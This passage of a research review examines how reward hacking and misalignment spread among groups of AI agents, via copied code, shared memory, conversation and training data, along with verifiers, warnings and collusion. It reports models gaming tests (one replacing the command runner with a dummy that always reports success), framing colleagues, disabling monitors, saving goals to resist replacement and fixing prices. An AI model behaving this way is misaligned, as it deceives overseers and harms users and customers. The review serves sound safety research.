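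The propagation factor R, the factor by which a small hacked share grows or shrinks at each step, largely accounts for these differences. Hu and colleagues estimated R for two models using the Gemma source's hack. They measured how often each model hacked after reading one hacked example and four honest ones, and how often it succeeded after reading five honest ones. R was below 1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets of tasks and for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set, and the hack declined in all of those chains. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, R was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when comments in the hacked example justified the hack, and below 1 when they did not.

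### How copying changes the hack

The Gemma source used a bare command to stop the test program. Later agents in the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains put that command inside otherwise normal code and added comments defending it. A language model rated these comments from 0 (no justification) to 5 (might convince a careful engineer). Across nine chains, both the share of hacks with a justification and the average rating rose.

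This could happen without any agent trying to persuade the next. If copies tend to keep the original's comments, hacks with a justification will multiply and those without one will die out, much as selection favoured the higher-scoring variant in the earlier example. The estimates of R fit this explanation, but Hu and colleagues did not trace which copies came from which originals.

They did test how readily other models copied the altered hack. The table compares the original Gemma source with the sixth agent of a Gemini 3.1 Pro chain. It gives the share of submissions that were confirmed hacks, both when targets read ten examples and when they shared a memory with the source.

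| Target | Ten examples, Gemma source | Ten examples, sixth agent | Shared memory, Gemma source | Shared memory, sixth agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 15.6% | 87.1% | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.7% | 83.2% | 0.3% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.1% | 59.8% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.6% | 43.8% | 13.0% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.1% | 24.2% | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
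| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A test with the original source would therefore have greatly understated how far the later version could spread. The comments may not be the only reason for the difference, because the sixth agent's code also looked more like a real solution.

Justifications can also spread through conversation. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, 2026) put three agents running the same model in a team with a scripted teammate. Each agent had a different coding task with one wrong test, so none could copy another's solution. In some teams, the teammate announced that it had written the expected answer into its code and that "everyone does it". Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% claimed that cheating was normal, compared with 3.4% when the teammate stayed silent. The cheating rate rose only from 62.9% to 66.2%. These are averages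 over seven models, and the teammate influenced only the models that already cheated sometimes but not always.

### How much honest work stops the spread?

If honest solutions dilute hacks, adding more of them should stop a growing chain. Hu and colleagues tested this on the hard-task chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro by mixing in honest solutions from elsewhere. Suppose a fraction π of the candidate submissions comes from this honest supply and the rest from the current agent. Only candidates that pass the flawed test reach the next agent. The propagation factor becomes

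R(π) = (1 − π)kθ₁ / ((1 − π)u₀ + π),

where k is the number of examples, θ₁ the chance of hacking after seeing one hacked example, and u₀ the chance of passing without a hack after seeing none. Adding honest work reduces the number of new hacks and increases the number of honest passes. With the measured values of θ₁ and u₀, R(π) falls to 1 when π is about 0.53.

The chains behaved roughly as predicted. The hacked share grew when no honest solutions were added, persisted at π = 0.36, and declined at 0.53 and 0.69. At 0.69, all three chains had stopped passing on hacks by the third step. But reversing the spread takes a lot of honest work. Every added solution passed, while many of the agent's own attempts failed, so at the threshold more than 53% of the passing submissions came from outside. The added solutions were also for hard tasks and had passed a stricter test, and a team with that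 many verified solutions would have less need of the flawed test.

### Spread through a network

In a chain, each agent learns from one predecessor. Vaid built 12 networks in which each of 256 agents saw six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels showing whether it had been accepted. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted correct code, and the other 191 were ordinary agents.

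In networks where the planted honest agents posted no warnings, the share of ordinary agents that cheated on the first of two problems rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. That share grew by an average of about 40% per round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Not all of this cheating came from the planted agent. Its six neighbours make up only about 3% of the ordinary agents, so most of the first 11% cannot have copied it directly. Vaid acknowledges that some agents cheated before any neighbour had. Seeing honest code fail may have prompted them, as it raised cheating in the experiment described earlier. Team size alone does not seem to explain it, since almost no agents in teams of 7 or 256 cheated when the record was empty. Honest work can therefore start cheating if it fails,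 instead of diluting it as passing work would. The growth after the first round and the gap between 44% and 2% are better evidence of copying.

The shape of the network may also affect how far cheating spreads. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. A difference is plausible because a cheat in a cluster keeps reaching the same agents, but Vaid says the experiment had little power to detect it. The final-round figure of 30% is a share of 764 agents, equivalent to four networks.

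Which problem the agents worked on mattered much more. Cheating spread through nearly a third of the agents on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents on a second problem cheated, even though the model and the kind of planted cheater were the same. This does not test whether agents carry the habit to new work, because each agent worked on only one problem. The number of agents also matches four of the 12 networks over four rounds, so the second problem probably went to separate networks. Two problems are too few to show what made the difference or how often a cheat would spread.

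It is also unclear how often such spread would start outside an experiment. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and Hu and colleagues trained their sources to hack. According to Vaid, *When Verification Becomes a Training Signal* (2026), a workshop paper by Muralimohan and colleagues on the spread of reward hacking, also began by inducing one agent to cheat.

### Does the hack stay with the agent?

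Vaid separately tested whether the effect of seeing a cheat persists. Agents first solved a problem with a record that either showed an accepted cheat or was empty, then solved a new problem with an empty record. When both problems were in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. In another experiment, a fresh agent took over the new problem with only the first agent's notes, and the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, that gap is about 1.3 standard errors, so the notes may not have carried over any of the effect.

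The cheating therefore depended mainly on what the agent still had in its context, and most of the effect disappeared when the conversation was removed. No agent's weights changed, so the agents had adopted a strategy and could not have acquired a lasting disposition to cheat from their teammates. The source agents that Hu and colleagues trained, however, have a disposition to hack in their weights, and clearing their context would not remove it.

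A strategy can still outlast every conversation if it is written down somewhere that later agents will read. Each agent in the chains started with no memory of the source but received working code that contained the hack. Vaid's notes were probably less effective at passing on the strategy because they did not include the record with the accepted cheat.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a more durable form of persistence, with ideas instead of code. They used an evolutionary search to write instructions that would lead an agent to adopt a belief, such as a deep concern for whales, and spread it. The beliefs survived the clearing of an agent's context because the agent had written them into its memory files, along with an instruction to copy them onward. Resetting the agents is therefore not enough if the files remain. The beliefs spread less well when the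 first agent could contact only one teammate, which then had to pass them to the rest. Because the search selected ideas for their ability to spread, these results are little evidence of how often an ordinary hack would persist.

### Who gets the work, and whose work survives

Managers of a team also affect how many hacks its members see. Hu and colleagues tested orchestrators, models that assign each task to one of several coders. Each orchestrator could choose a source that had learned to hack or any of three commercial models that had not been trained to hack. Its instructions were to get tasks solved correctly at low cost, and it could see each coder's earlier submissions and record of passes. For comparison, the experimenters replaced the source with a version of the same model that had not learned to hack, keeping the name, listed size and cost the same. Several orchestrators gave more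 work to the hacking version, and some still did so when the experimenters removed the sizes and costs and asked only for correct solutions.

This preference can increase copying even if the orchestrator never writes a hack itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hacking coder passes 95% of its tasks and three honest coders each pass 50% of theirs. If each coder gets a quarter of the tasks, 39% of the passing work comes from the hacker. If the orchestrator gives the hacker half of the tasks, the hacker's share rises to 66%, and so does the chance that an example read by another agent is the hacker's work.

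When a model combined several coders' solutions into a final answer, as described earlier, hacks almost never survived if an honest coder had also passed. When none had, the outcome depended on which model combined them. Gemini 3.1 Pro delivered a hack in 35% of cases with the Qwen source and 13% with the Gemma source, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 did so in at most about 2% with either. Qwen3-235B delivered none, although it had copied the Qwen source's hack in 41% of its submissions when it wrote its own code from ten examples. The percentages for the Qwen source are consistent with a sample of only about 13 tasks, so the ranking could easily change. Even so, aggregation is least reliable on tasks with few honest passes, where the chains also did worst.

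### Reviewing the code

A team could ask each coder to check its own work. Hu and colleagues tried this with coders that were following plans from the Qwen source. After each attempt, a message asked the coder whether its program solved the problem or only exploited the grader, and told it to rewrite the program if it was an exploit. Hacking fell for every coder tested, but most still produced some hacks.

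An experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gives reason for caution about self-review. The model learned to hack even though its training instructions described several hacks and said only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. Afterwards it could still identify the tricks as hacks in multiple-choice questions, but when asked about its own use of one, it often claimed that the trick prevented reward hacking. The coders in the self-review test had not been trained to hack, so they may judge their own work more accurately.

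A separate verifier, which accepts or rejects each submission, blocked most hacks. When rejections also went back to the planner and coder as feedback, every verifier reduced the number of hacks delivered, and several brought it to nearly zero. Most verifiers accepted more hacks when they could see that the submission had passed the flawed test. With that information, verifiers were also generally more likely to accept hacks from commercial models than from open ones, perhaps because the commercial models' code looked more convincing.

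Verifiers also rejected honest solutions, including the verifiers that let through few or no hacks. This wastes work, and it can also weaken the verifier's effect on copying. If a verifier accepts hacks with probability a_H and other passing work with probability a_N, and only accepted work reaches the next agent, the propagation factor becomes

R_gate = R × a_H / a_N.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, R is 3.40, so the verifier must accept hacks less than 29% as often as other work to stop a small share of hacks from growing. A verifier that accepts 10% of hacks and 50% of other work brings R down to 0.68. One that accepts 10% of hacks and only 30% of other work leaves R at 1.13, because it removes too much of the honest code that would have diluted the hacks. If R is at the upper end of its confidence interval, 6.34, neither verifier would stop the growth. The formula also assumes the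 verifier's acceptance rates stay the same, which may not hold if hacks become more convincing along the chain.

Model reviewers often seem to reject good code. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested them on hardware designs and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct work. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped most. The paper also recommends combining different models rather than asking one model repeatedly. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models often judged that correct programs failed their requirements, and that more elaborate instructions could make this worse. Both studies concern ordinary errors, so their reviewers might do better or worse on deliberate hacks.

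### Rejections and warnings

A reviewer's rejection limits copying only if it affects what other agents read. In one experiment, Vaid had GPT-5.6 Luna review cheats by other agents running the same model. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it (34%) cheated. Some might have cheated anyway, since the share of agents that cheated with an empty record ranged from 0% to 44% in other experiments. The calculation for verifiers assumes that rejected work never reaches the next agent, but Vaid's reviewer only changed the work's label. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected code from the record works better.

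Reversing an acceptance after an audit also left the code in view, and 68% of agents still copied it. And agents may copy the cheat before the audit finds it.

Warnings from honest agents took little effort and worked better, at least when the record didn't label the cheat. When Vaid showed agents an unlabelled record from six teammates, one of whom had cheated, 61 of 80 cheated. After one message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 of 80 did, and after two messages only 2 did. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. A note placed above an honest agent's code in the record, rather than in the chat, made almost no difference.

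The same warning worked much less well when the record called the cheat accepted. With the warning in view, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the record left the cheat unlabelled. Vaid concludes that warnings should reach the team before the system accepts the work. This advice is sensible, but the experiment varied the label, not when the warning arrived. Even an early warning might lose its effect once the cheat has been accepted.

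Endorsements seem to have less influence than warnings. In Vaid's experiments, a chat message in which the cheater recommended its approach did not affect copying. Similarly, Ozer and colleagues found that a teammate that reported following the specification and leaving the faulty test failing reduced cheating from 62.9% to 55.7%, a larger change than the increase caused by the cheating teammate.

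A warning can also come from the designers. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them. A general prohibition may not protect agents from reward hacks in the same way, since many of Vaid's agents copied cheats despite an explicit rule against cheating. Telling agents that someone is watching may not help either. When Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat, those teams discussed their tasks there twice as often as the others, although their instructions forbade it.

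## Does learning to reward hack make agents misaligned more broadly, and can that spread?

An agent that learned to reward hack in training keeps the tendency when its context is cleared, and the training may also have changed its behaviour outside coding. If it also deceives its users or undermines its supervisors, that is a bigger problem than bad code for any group of agents it joins. Researchers disagree about how often learning to reward hack causes this broader misalignment, and few have tested whether the misalignment can spread to other agents.

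### From one fault to many

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning language models on insecure code. In conversations unrelated to code, the models claimed that humans should be enslaved, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to reward hacking. Its training examples were simple conversations in which an assistant games the way its work is scored, and many had nothing to do with computers. The fine-tuned models also reward hacked on new tasks, including more realistic ones. Some, but not all, became misaligned in other ways.

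In both cases the models learned by imitating examples that someone else had chosen. An example of an assistant cheating may teach a model what kind of character the assistant is, as well as how to cheat. A model that discovers a hack during reinforcement learning gets a high reward without being shown such an example, so it might not change in the same way.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that learning to reward hack can make models misaligned more broadly. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in coding environments that Anthropic uses to train Claude. According to later researchers, models that learned to hack there became misaligned on a range of unrelated tests, covering sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to be aligned. The environments and model weights are private, so outsiders could not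 tell whether the result depended on those particular environments or models.

### An open reproduction

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b. Olmo's developers publish the model from each stage of training, so the researchers could add their own stage before the model had learned to act as an assistant. OpenAI released only the finished GPT-OSS models.

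One version of the experiment prepared the models much as Hu and colleagues prepared their source agents. About 70,000 invented documents described three ways to trick a test program, and all three worked on the programming problems that the models later practised on. A second version left out the documents and used instructions that described the tricks and asked the model not to use them. The researchers also combined the two versions because of a configuration error.

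When the instructions described the tricks, all four models learned to hack under most training settings. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their training runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Misalignment was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues used Anthropic's six tests and averaged the results into one score. They tightened the grading, which had been counting gibberish and misunderstandings by smaller models as misalignment. The table shows some of their most misaligned models. The fourth column covers a test in which the model can frame a human colleague to gain more control over a company's resources. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

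| Source of knowledge about the tricks | Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Olmo 7B | 4.3% | 18% | 1.5% |
| Instructions | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 2.2% |
| Instructions | GPT-OSS-20b | 4.1% | 4% | 4.1% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
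| Documents | Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |
| Both | Olmo 7B, second run | 14.8% | 71% | 3.6% |

Framing a colleague accounts for about four-fifths of the two highest averages. GPT-OSS-20b is the exception in the table, because most of its score came from an evaluation of whether it would disable a system that monitors it. A model that frames a colleague in 71% of trials is alarming, but "broadly misaligned" describes it poorly if it averages under 4% on the other evaluations. The model has something to gain from framing a colleague, as it does from hacking a test. Perhaps these models had learned to take whatever advantage a situation offers, which would show up less in open-ended questions about their views.

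Golechha and colleagues gave some models the same reinforcement learning with the tricks disabled, and comparison with these controls also weakens the most striking result. Olmo 32B scored significantly higher after learning to hack than its control did. The difference was less clear for the first run of Olmo 7B, because its control had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Models from two runs of Olmo 7B that differed only in their random seed framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials, so chance also affected the results.

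Some of the misalignment may have come from the documents. Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120b scored significantly higher on misalignment after training on them, before training on any problems. Anthropic had reported no such increase.

But the low averages don't necessarily mean reward hacking is a weak cause of misalignment. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the method that first revealed emergent misalignment, its misalignment score rose by only about 4 percentage points. Either this model is hard to misalign or the tests miss much of what changes.

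### A null result

A second team, publishing in July 2026, found almost no broad misalignment. It trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a varied set of programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Nobody told the models about the hacks, in documents or in instructions, so they had to find them. There were many more than three hacks, and some depended on the details of the problem.

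Both models learned to hack. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before hacking. In one environment designed to block simple tricks, it replaced the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always reported success. The trained models also attempted hacks much more often on tasks they had never seen, including those of ImpossibleBench. But they tended to try the first exploit they thought of and then stop, and in some new environments they overlooked hacks that the team had expected them to find.

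Both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests. Kimi K2.5 sometimes disabled the monitor, but it had also done so before the training. The team then tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models, partway through training, that reward hacking was completely unacceptable. They reasoned that a model that kept hacking despite this rule might come to disregard other rules. Hacking dipped and then recovered, and the misalignment scores did not change.

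The team concluded that its models had learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, but not a general drive to maximise reward or a bad character. The training may have been too weak to produce more. Kimi K2.5 was difficult to train, and GPT-OSS-120b began to produce random text near the end of its run, so the team discarded that part.

### Why might the results differ?

One possible explanation is that the invented documents teach a model that reward hacking is a recognised kind of AI misbehaviour, so when it later hacks, it also takes on other traits it associates with misbehaving AIs. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b read no such documents in the July experiment and did not become misaligned. However, Olmo 32B scored about the same whether it learned of the hacks from documents or from instructions, and Anthropic also found misalignment without documents. Instructions that describe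 the hacks and forbid them may create the same association. If so, the July models did not become misaligned because nobody had described the hacks to them in any form.

The variety of hacks could also matter. If a model can succeed on every task with one of three tricks, cheating might become part of how it acts in general, while a model that needs a different trick for each task might only learn separate skills. The July team suggested this after seeing its results and did not find it very convincing. Anthropic's production environments were probably at least as varied, yet they produced the strongest misalignment.

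The two later experiments largely agree about GPT-OSS-120b, the only model they both used, so much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing Olmo with other models. In the British experiment, GPT-OSS-120b's misalignment hardly rose when the instructions described the tricks, and fell significantly when the documents and instructions were combined.

GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 still became broadly misaligned when the July team fine-tuned them on bad examples, as Betley and colleagues had done with other models. Their resistance therefore seems to be specific to reinforcement learning, possibly because both had already been through their developers' full training, which may have taught them to behave well in conversation whatever they do in code. The Olmo models had not, and neither had the model Anthropic started from in its experiment with documents. GPT-OSS-20b fits this explanation less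 well, because it had also been through full training and still disabled the monitor in 18% of trials.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning also affects how misaligned it becomes. With a higher penalty, their models more often hacked without mentioning it in their reasoning. They suspect that such a model has only memorised the hack, so its other behaviour changes less. Their results for Olmo 7B do not support this, since its average misalignment was 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% with the highest penalty in that experiment.

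Separating these explanations would require training the same models with and without documents, on few hacks and on many, starting from both unfinished and finished versions. Publication bias may also have distorted the evidence, since several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way reportedly failed and were never published.

Studies of inoculation prompting, a proposed remedy, give conflicting results. The method tells models during training that hacking is acceptable, which is meant to stop them from associating the hack with disobedience. Anthropic reduced misalignment this way, but when Golechha and colleagues tried several such instructions on Olmo 7B, the highest rates of framing a colleague and disabling the monitor occurred in models trained with these instructions.

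### What later models inherit through training

A disposition in a model's weights reaches a group most directly when someone runs many copies of the model, because every copy already has it. A model can also acquire a disposition by training on another model's output, as when a newer version trains partly on an older version's transcripts. OpenAI's goblins, described earlier, spread this way.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, showed that broad misalignment can spread this way. They first made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which look harmless but are known to have this effect. Its average score on four misalignment tests rose from 0.03 to 0.49. They then asked the misaligned model questions about itself and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the answers.

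The fresh copy became slightly more misaligned on average than the model that had written the answers. It did worse on the two tests of actions (framing a colleague and disabling a monitor) but better on the two tests of what a model says. Training on an ordinary GPT-4.1's self-descriptions had no similar effect, so something about the misaligned model's answers caused the misalignment, rather than the training format.

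A reward hacker's self-descriptions might spread less misalignment to other models, because the model may still describe itself normally. When Tagade and colleagues asked models fine-tuned on various harmful datasets who they were, most gave many different and often false answers, as if they had lost a stable identity. But GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code usually still identified itself correctly, although its answers became erratic when it had to reply in Python code. The transfer experiment covered only GPT-4.1 and the aesthetic data, so it does not show whether a reward hacker's self-descriptions would spread less misalignment.

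Training data can also transfer a trait without mentioning it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls or a tendency towards misalignment, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" trained on the numbers acquired the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out any that seemed to refer to it. They observed this when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when the base models differed.

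A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small step towards matching those outputs, with squared error as the measure, its own weights move by

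Δ′ = ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step. The student's movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

Δ · Δ′ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst neither towards nor away from it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different matrix, the two no longer combine into a square, and the guarantee disappears. The argument covers a single small step, so it does not say how much of a trait survives a full course of training.

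Tagade and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning is a likely reason for their result. But their misaligned model's answers also differed visibly from those of an ordinary GPT-4.1, and the fresh copy may have learned from the content of those answers. Fine-tuning a different base model on the same answers would help separate these explanations, because any effect of subliminal learning should then mostly disappear.

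Developers often meet the shared-base condition, because they train new versions of a model from the same base and use older versions to generate training data. Even if a developer removes every hacked program from that data, the new version might still inherit a disposition to hack from the programs that remain. No study seems to have tested this with a model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning.

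Further training can weaken the misalignment a model has learned. Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4.1 again on 2,000 harmless examples, such as correct medical advice or general knowledge questions, and its average misalignment score fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. The same treatment removed less of the misalignment in Seed-OSS-36B. A low score after such training doesn't prove that the misalignment is gone, because it can persist in situations the tests don't cover, as the insecure-code model's replies in Python suggest.

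### What passes through conversation

Conversation cannot change an agent's weights, but it could make the agent behave badly across unrelated tasks for as long as the conversation or notes from it remain in its context. No study found so far shows that a broadly misaligned agent can do this to another by conversation alone, though several experiments show narrower effects.

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether misalignment spreads between agents. In it, three language models played games in which each player either gains by betraying the others or must trust them to cooperate. In each of five rounds, the players talked and then chose. Before and after the game, one player answered yes-or-no questions that measure traits such as a belief that the ends justify the means. In some games, the other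 two players had the same neutral instructions as that player. In others, one was told to value cooperation and the other to win, by lying if necessary.

With neutral opponents, agreement that the ends justify the means rose by 19 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 10 for Llama-3.3-70B. With the mixed pair, which included a malicious player, it rose by 28 and 31 points respectively. In both cases, agreement fell by 7 points for Qwen2.5-72B and barely changed for gpt-oss-120b. The larger rises with the mixed pair suggest that the presence of a malicious player affects some models.

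However, the players also experienced betrayal and the losses it caused, so the conversation was not the only possible cause. They answered the second set of questions with the game still in their context, and may have been answering in the role of a ruthless player. The effect of repeating the original instructions during the game supports this reading. Those instructions begin by calling the model a competitive game player, and repeating them made the shift larger for DeepSeek and Llama and reversed its direction for Qwen. Chang and colleagues instead argue that the instructions leave out the model's cooperative traits and so crowd them out. The experiment measured only answers to a questionnaire, and did not test whether the changed player would change other agents.

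*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tracked an influence from agent to agent. The researchers told the first of six agents to favour a three-digit number that the model links to a particular animal. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to favour 613, for instance, makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The agents then talked in a chain, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. Every agent in the chain named the lion more often than it would have otherwise, but the effect weakened at each step.

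Some of that effect came from having any conversation, because random numbers also made agents name the lion more often, though by a smaller amount. The link between number and animal is specific to one model, much as subliminal learning depends on a shared base model, so the effect should not carry through a chain of different models.

Weckbecker and colleagues report that the same method can make later agents less truthful on a set of questions about common misconceptions. They compare numbers chosen to reduce truthfulness with numbers chosen to increase it, which makes any gap larger than it would be in a comparison with ordinary conversation. Giving more wrong answers to such questions would also be much less serious than sabotage or deceit. The version listed for ICML replaces "Viral Misalignment" in the subtitle of *Thought Virus* with "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which better describes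 the main result.

Openly stated ideas can spread further. Some of the self-spreading beliefs that Papadopoulos and colleagues designed were harmful. One of these, that AI should dominate humans, spread through teams of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 agents, but not through teams of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini agents that adopted the belief dropped their assigned work, wrote files to preserve it and discussed "purging" teammates that had not adopted it. In one of 20 trials, they probed the settings of the cloud server they appeared to be running on.

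This is a fairly wide range of bad behaviour, and it reached agents through messages alone. But it all served one doctrine, which the first agent was given in its instructions and was instructed to spread. The experiment doesn't show that an agent with a bad disposition would spread it by working alongside others.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also measured how reliably agents pass on an idea when they meet in pairs and lose their context afterwards. The ideas were instructions to perform an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency or deleting files. About 88% of the agents that adopted the instructions stored them in a file that is loaded into their own instructions at the start of each session. These agents passed them on in 55% of later meetings. The other 12% stored them elsewhere and passed them on in only 17%. The average across both groups is about 50%, so the instructions would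 keep spreading if each affected agent met more than two unaffected ones.

Beliefs changed more than instructions to act as they passed between agents. In one chain, a call for AI rights had lost its political content after several meetings, and only the custom of acknowledging other agents as minds remained. The idea spread just as well without that content. Harmful content can even make an idea harder to spread, because many models refuse it. The search did find versions that kept their meaning, mainly by telling each agent to copy the text word for word.

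These ideas did poorly outside such arrangements. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether they could spread through posts on a simulated social network, the agents were more suspicious, unrelated posts diluted the message, and the same search found no ideas that spread. They also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no sign that any had been very successful.

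An agent can also pass a misaligned goal to a later agent through saved memory. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a misaligned goal that it could not act on at the time, such as preventing its own replacement. In 58% of runs, the agent saved the goal to its memory and a later agent with ordinary instructions carried it out. This still happened in 18% of runs when the first agent's instructions described only what it cared about, without stating a goal. Even in those runs, the researchers checked only whether the later agent took one particular action, not whether it had adopted the values behind that action or would misbehave in other ways.

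The missing experiment would pair a model that became misaligned by learning to hack, such as the Olmo model that frames its colleague in 65% of trials, with an ordinary model on a shared task, with no instruction to spread anything. The ordinary model would then take all six misalignment tests, once with the conversation in its context and once without. Testing a third model that had interacted only with the ordinary one would show whether any change spreads further.

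## Which failures appear in groups of agents that behave well alone?

In most of the experiments so far, at least one agent had a fault before it interacted with the others, such as a learned hack, a proxy goal or a harmful instruction. A group can also fail when none of its members has such a fault. Copies of one model may all choose the same sensible option when only one of them can have it, or several agents may follow instructions that conflict. Testing a single agent for reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation would not predict these failures. Researchers disagree about whether some other single-agent test could.

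### Copies that make the same choice

Some of the clearest examples come from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes experiments on groups of Claude agents. In one, 30 agents running the same model started building a game together at the same time. Each could name its own branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 of them picked the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When another group had to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of the same two kinds of program. The agents in this group could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar problems.

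These choices are correlated in the same way as the failures of identical copies discussed earlier, but each choice is harmless by itself. Suppose an agent picks the most popular branch name 60% of the time. An agent working alone never has a clash, but two agents both pick that name 36% of the time, and among 30 agents a clash is practically certain. Testing one agent in 30 separate runs would probably have revealed this preference, but a tester would have had no reason to count it as a fault.

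The same tendency did more damage when agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. Retrying after a refusal makes sense for a single agent, as chopping at a steady pace did for the agent in the grid of trees.

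Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, although whether this works depends on their instructions and on the model. It also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and not all be Claude models. This variation should help, but perhaps less than hoped, since Kohli found that models from seven families still made many of the same errors.

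### Collusion between sellers

Agents that think alike may also stop competing. Anthropic had three to eight agents play a Bertrand game, a standard model of price competition, in which each tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, the cheapest seller gets all the customers, so sellers with equal costs undercut each other until the price is close to cost. These agents all paid the same wholesale price, but when they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

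According to Anthropic, they also colluded without a private channel, by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public list. This is weaker evidence, because genuine competitors with equal costs would also end up with matching prices. Collusion means keeping the price above the competitive level, and the post does not report how high the matched prices were.

A seller doesn't need to misunderstand its goal to collude. Suppose n sellers charge the same price p, each unit costs them c, and they sell D units per round between them. Each earns (p − c)D/n per round. A seller that slightly undercuts the others earns almost (p − c)D once, but nothing afterwards if they respond by cutting their prices to cost. If a seller values each round at δ times the one before, keeping to the shared price is worth

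(p − c)D / (n(1 − δ)),

which is at least (p − c)D when δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Three sellers can therefore sustain the price if δ is at least 2/3, and eight if it is at least 7/8. This resembles specification gaming, because "maximise profit" leaves out the law and the customers' interests. But the loophole exists only when there are rivals to collude with.

A LessWrong post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, reports similar behaviour in a simulated market, where models from every major developer used an optional chat to form cartels. Nothing in their instructions suggested this, but the instructions did describe each agent as a pure execution algorithm whose only goal was to maximise profit, which may have discouraged the agents from considering anything else.

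Talking about a deal does not prove collusion. *Colosseum* (2026) audits groups of agents by looking for evidence that some of them acted together on a hidden objective, then measuring the harm to the group's original task. By this standard, an agreement on minimum prices matters only if the agents then follow it.

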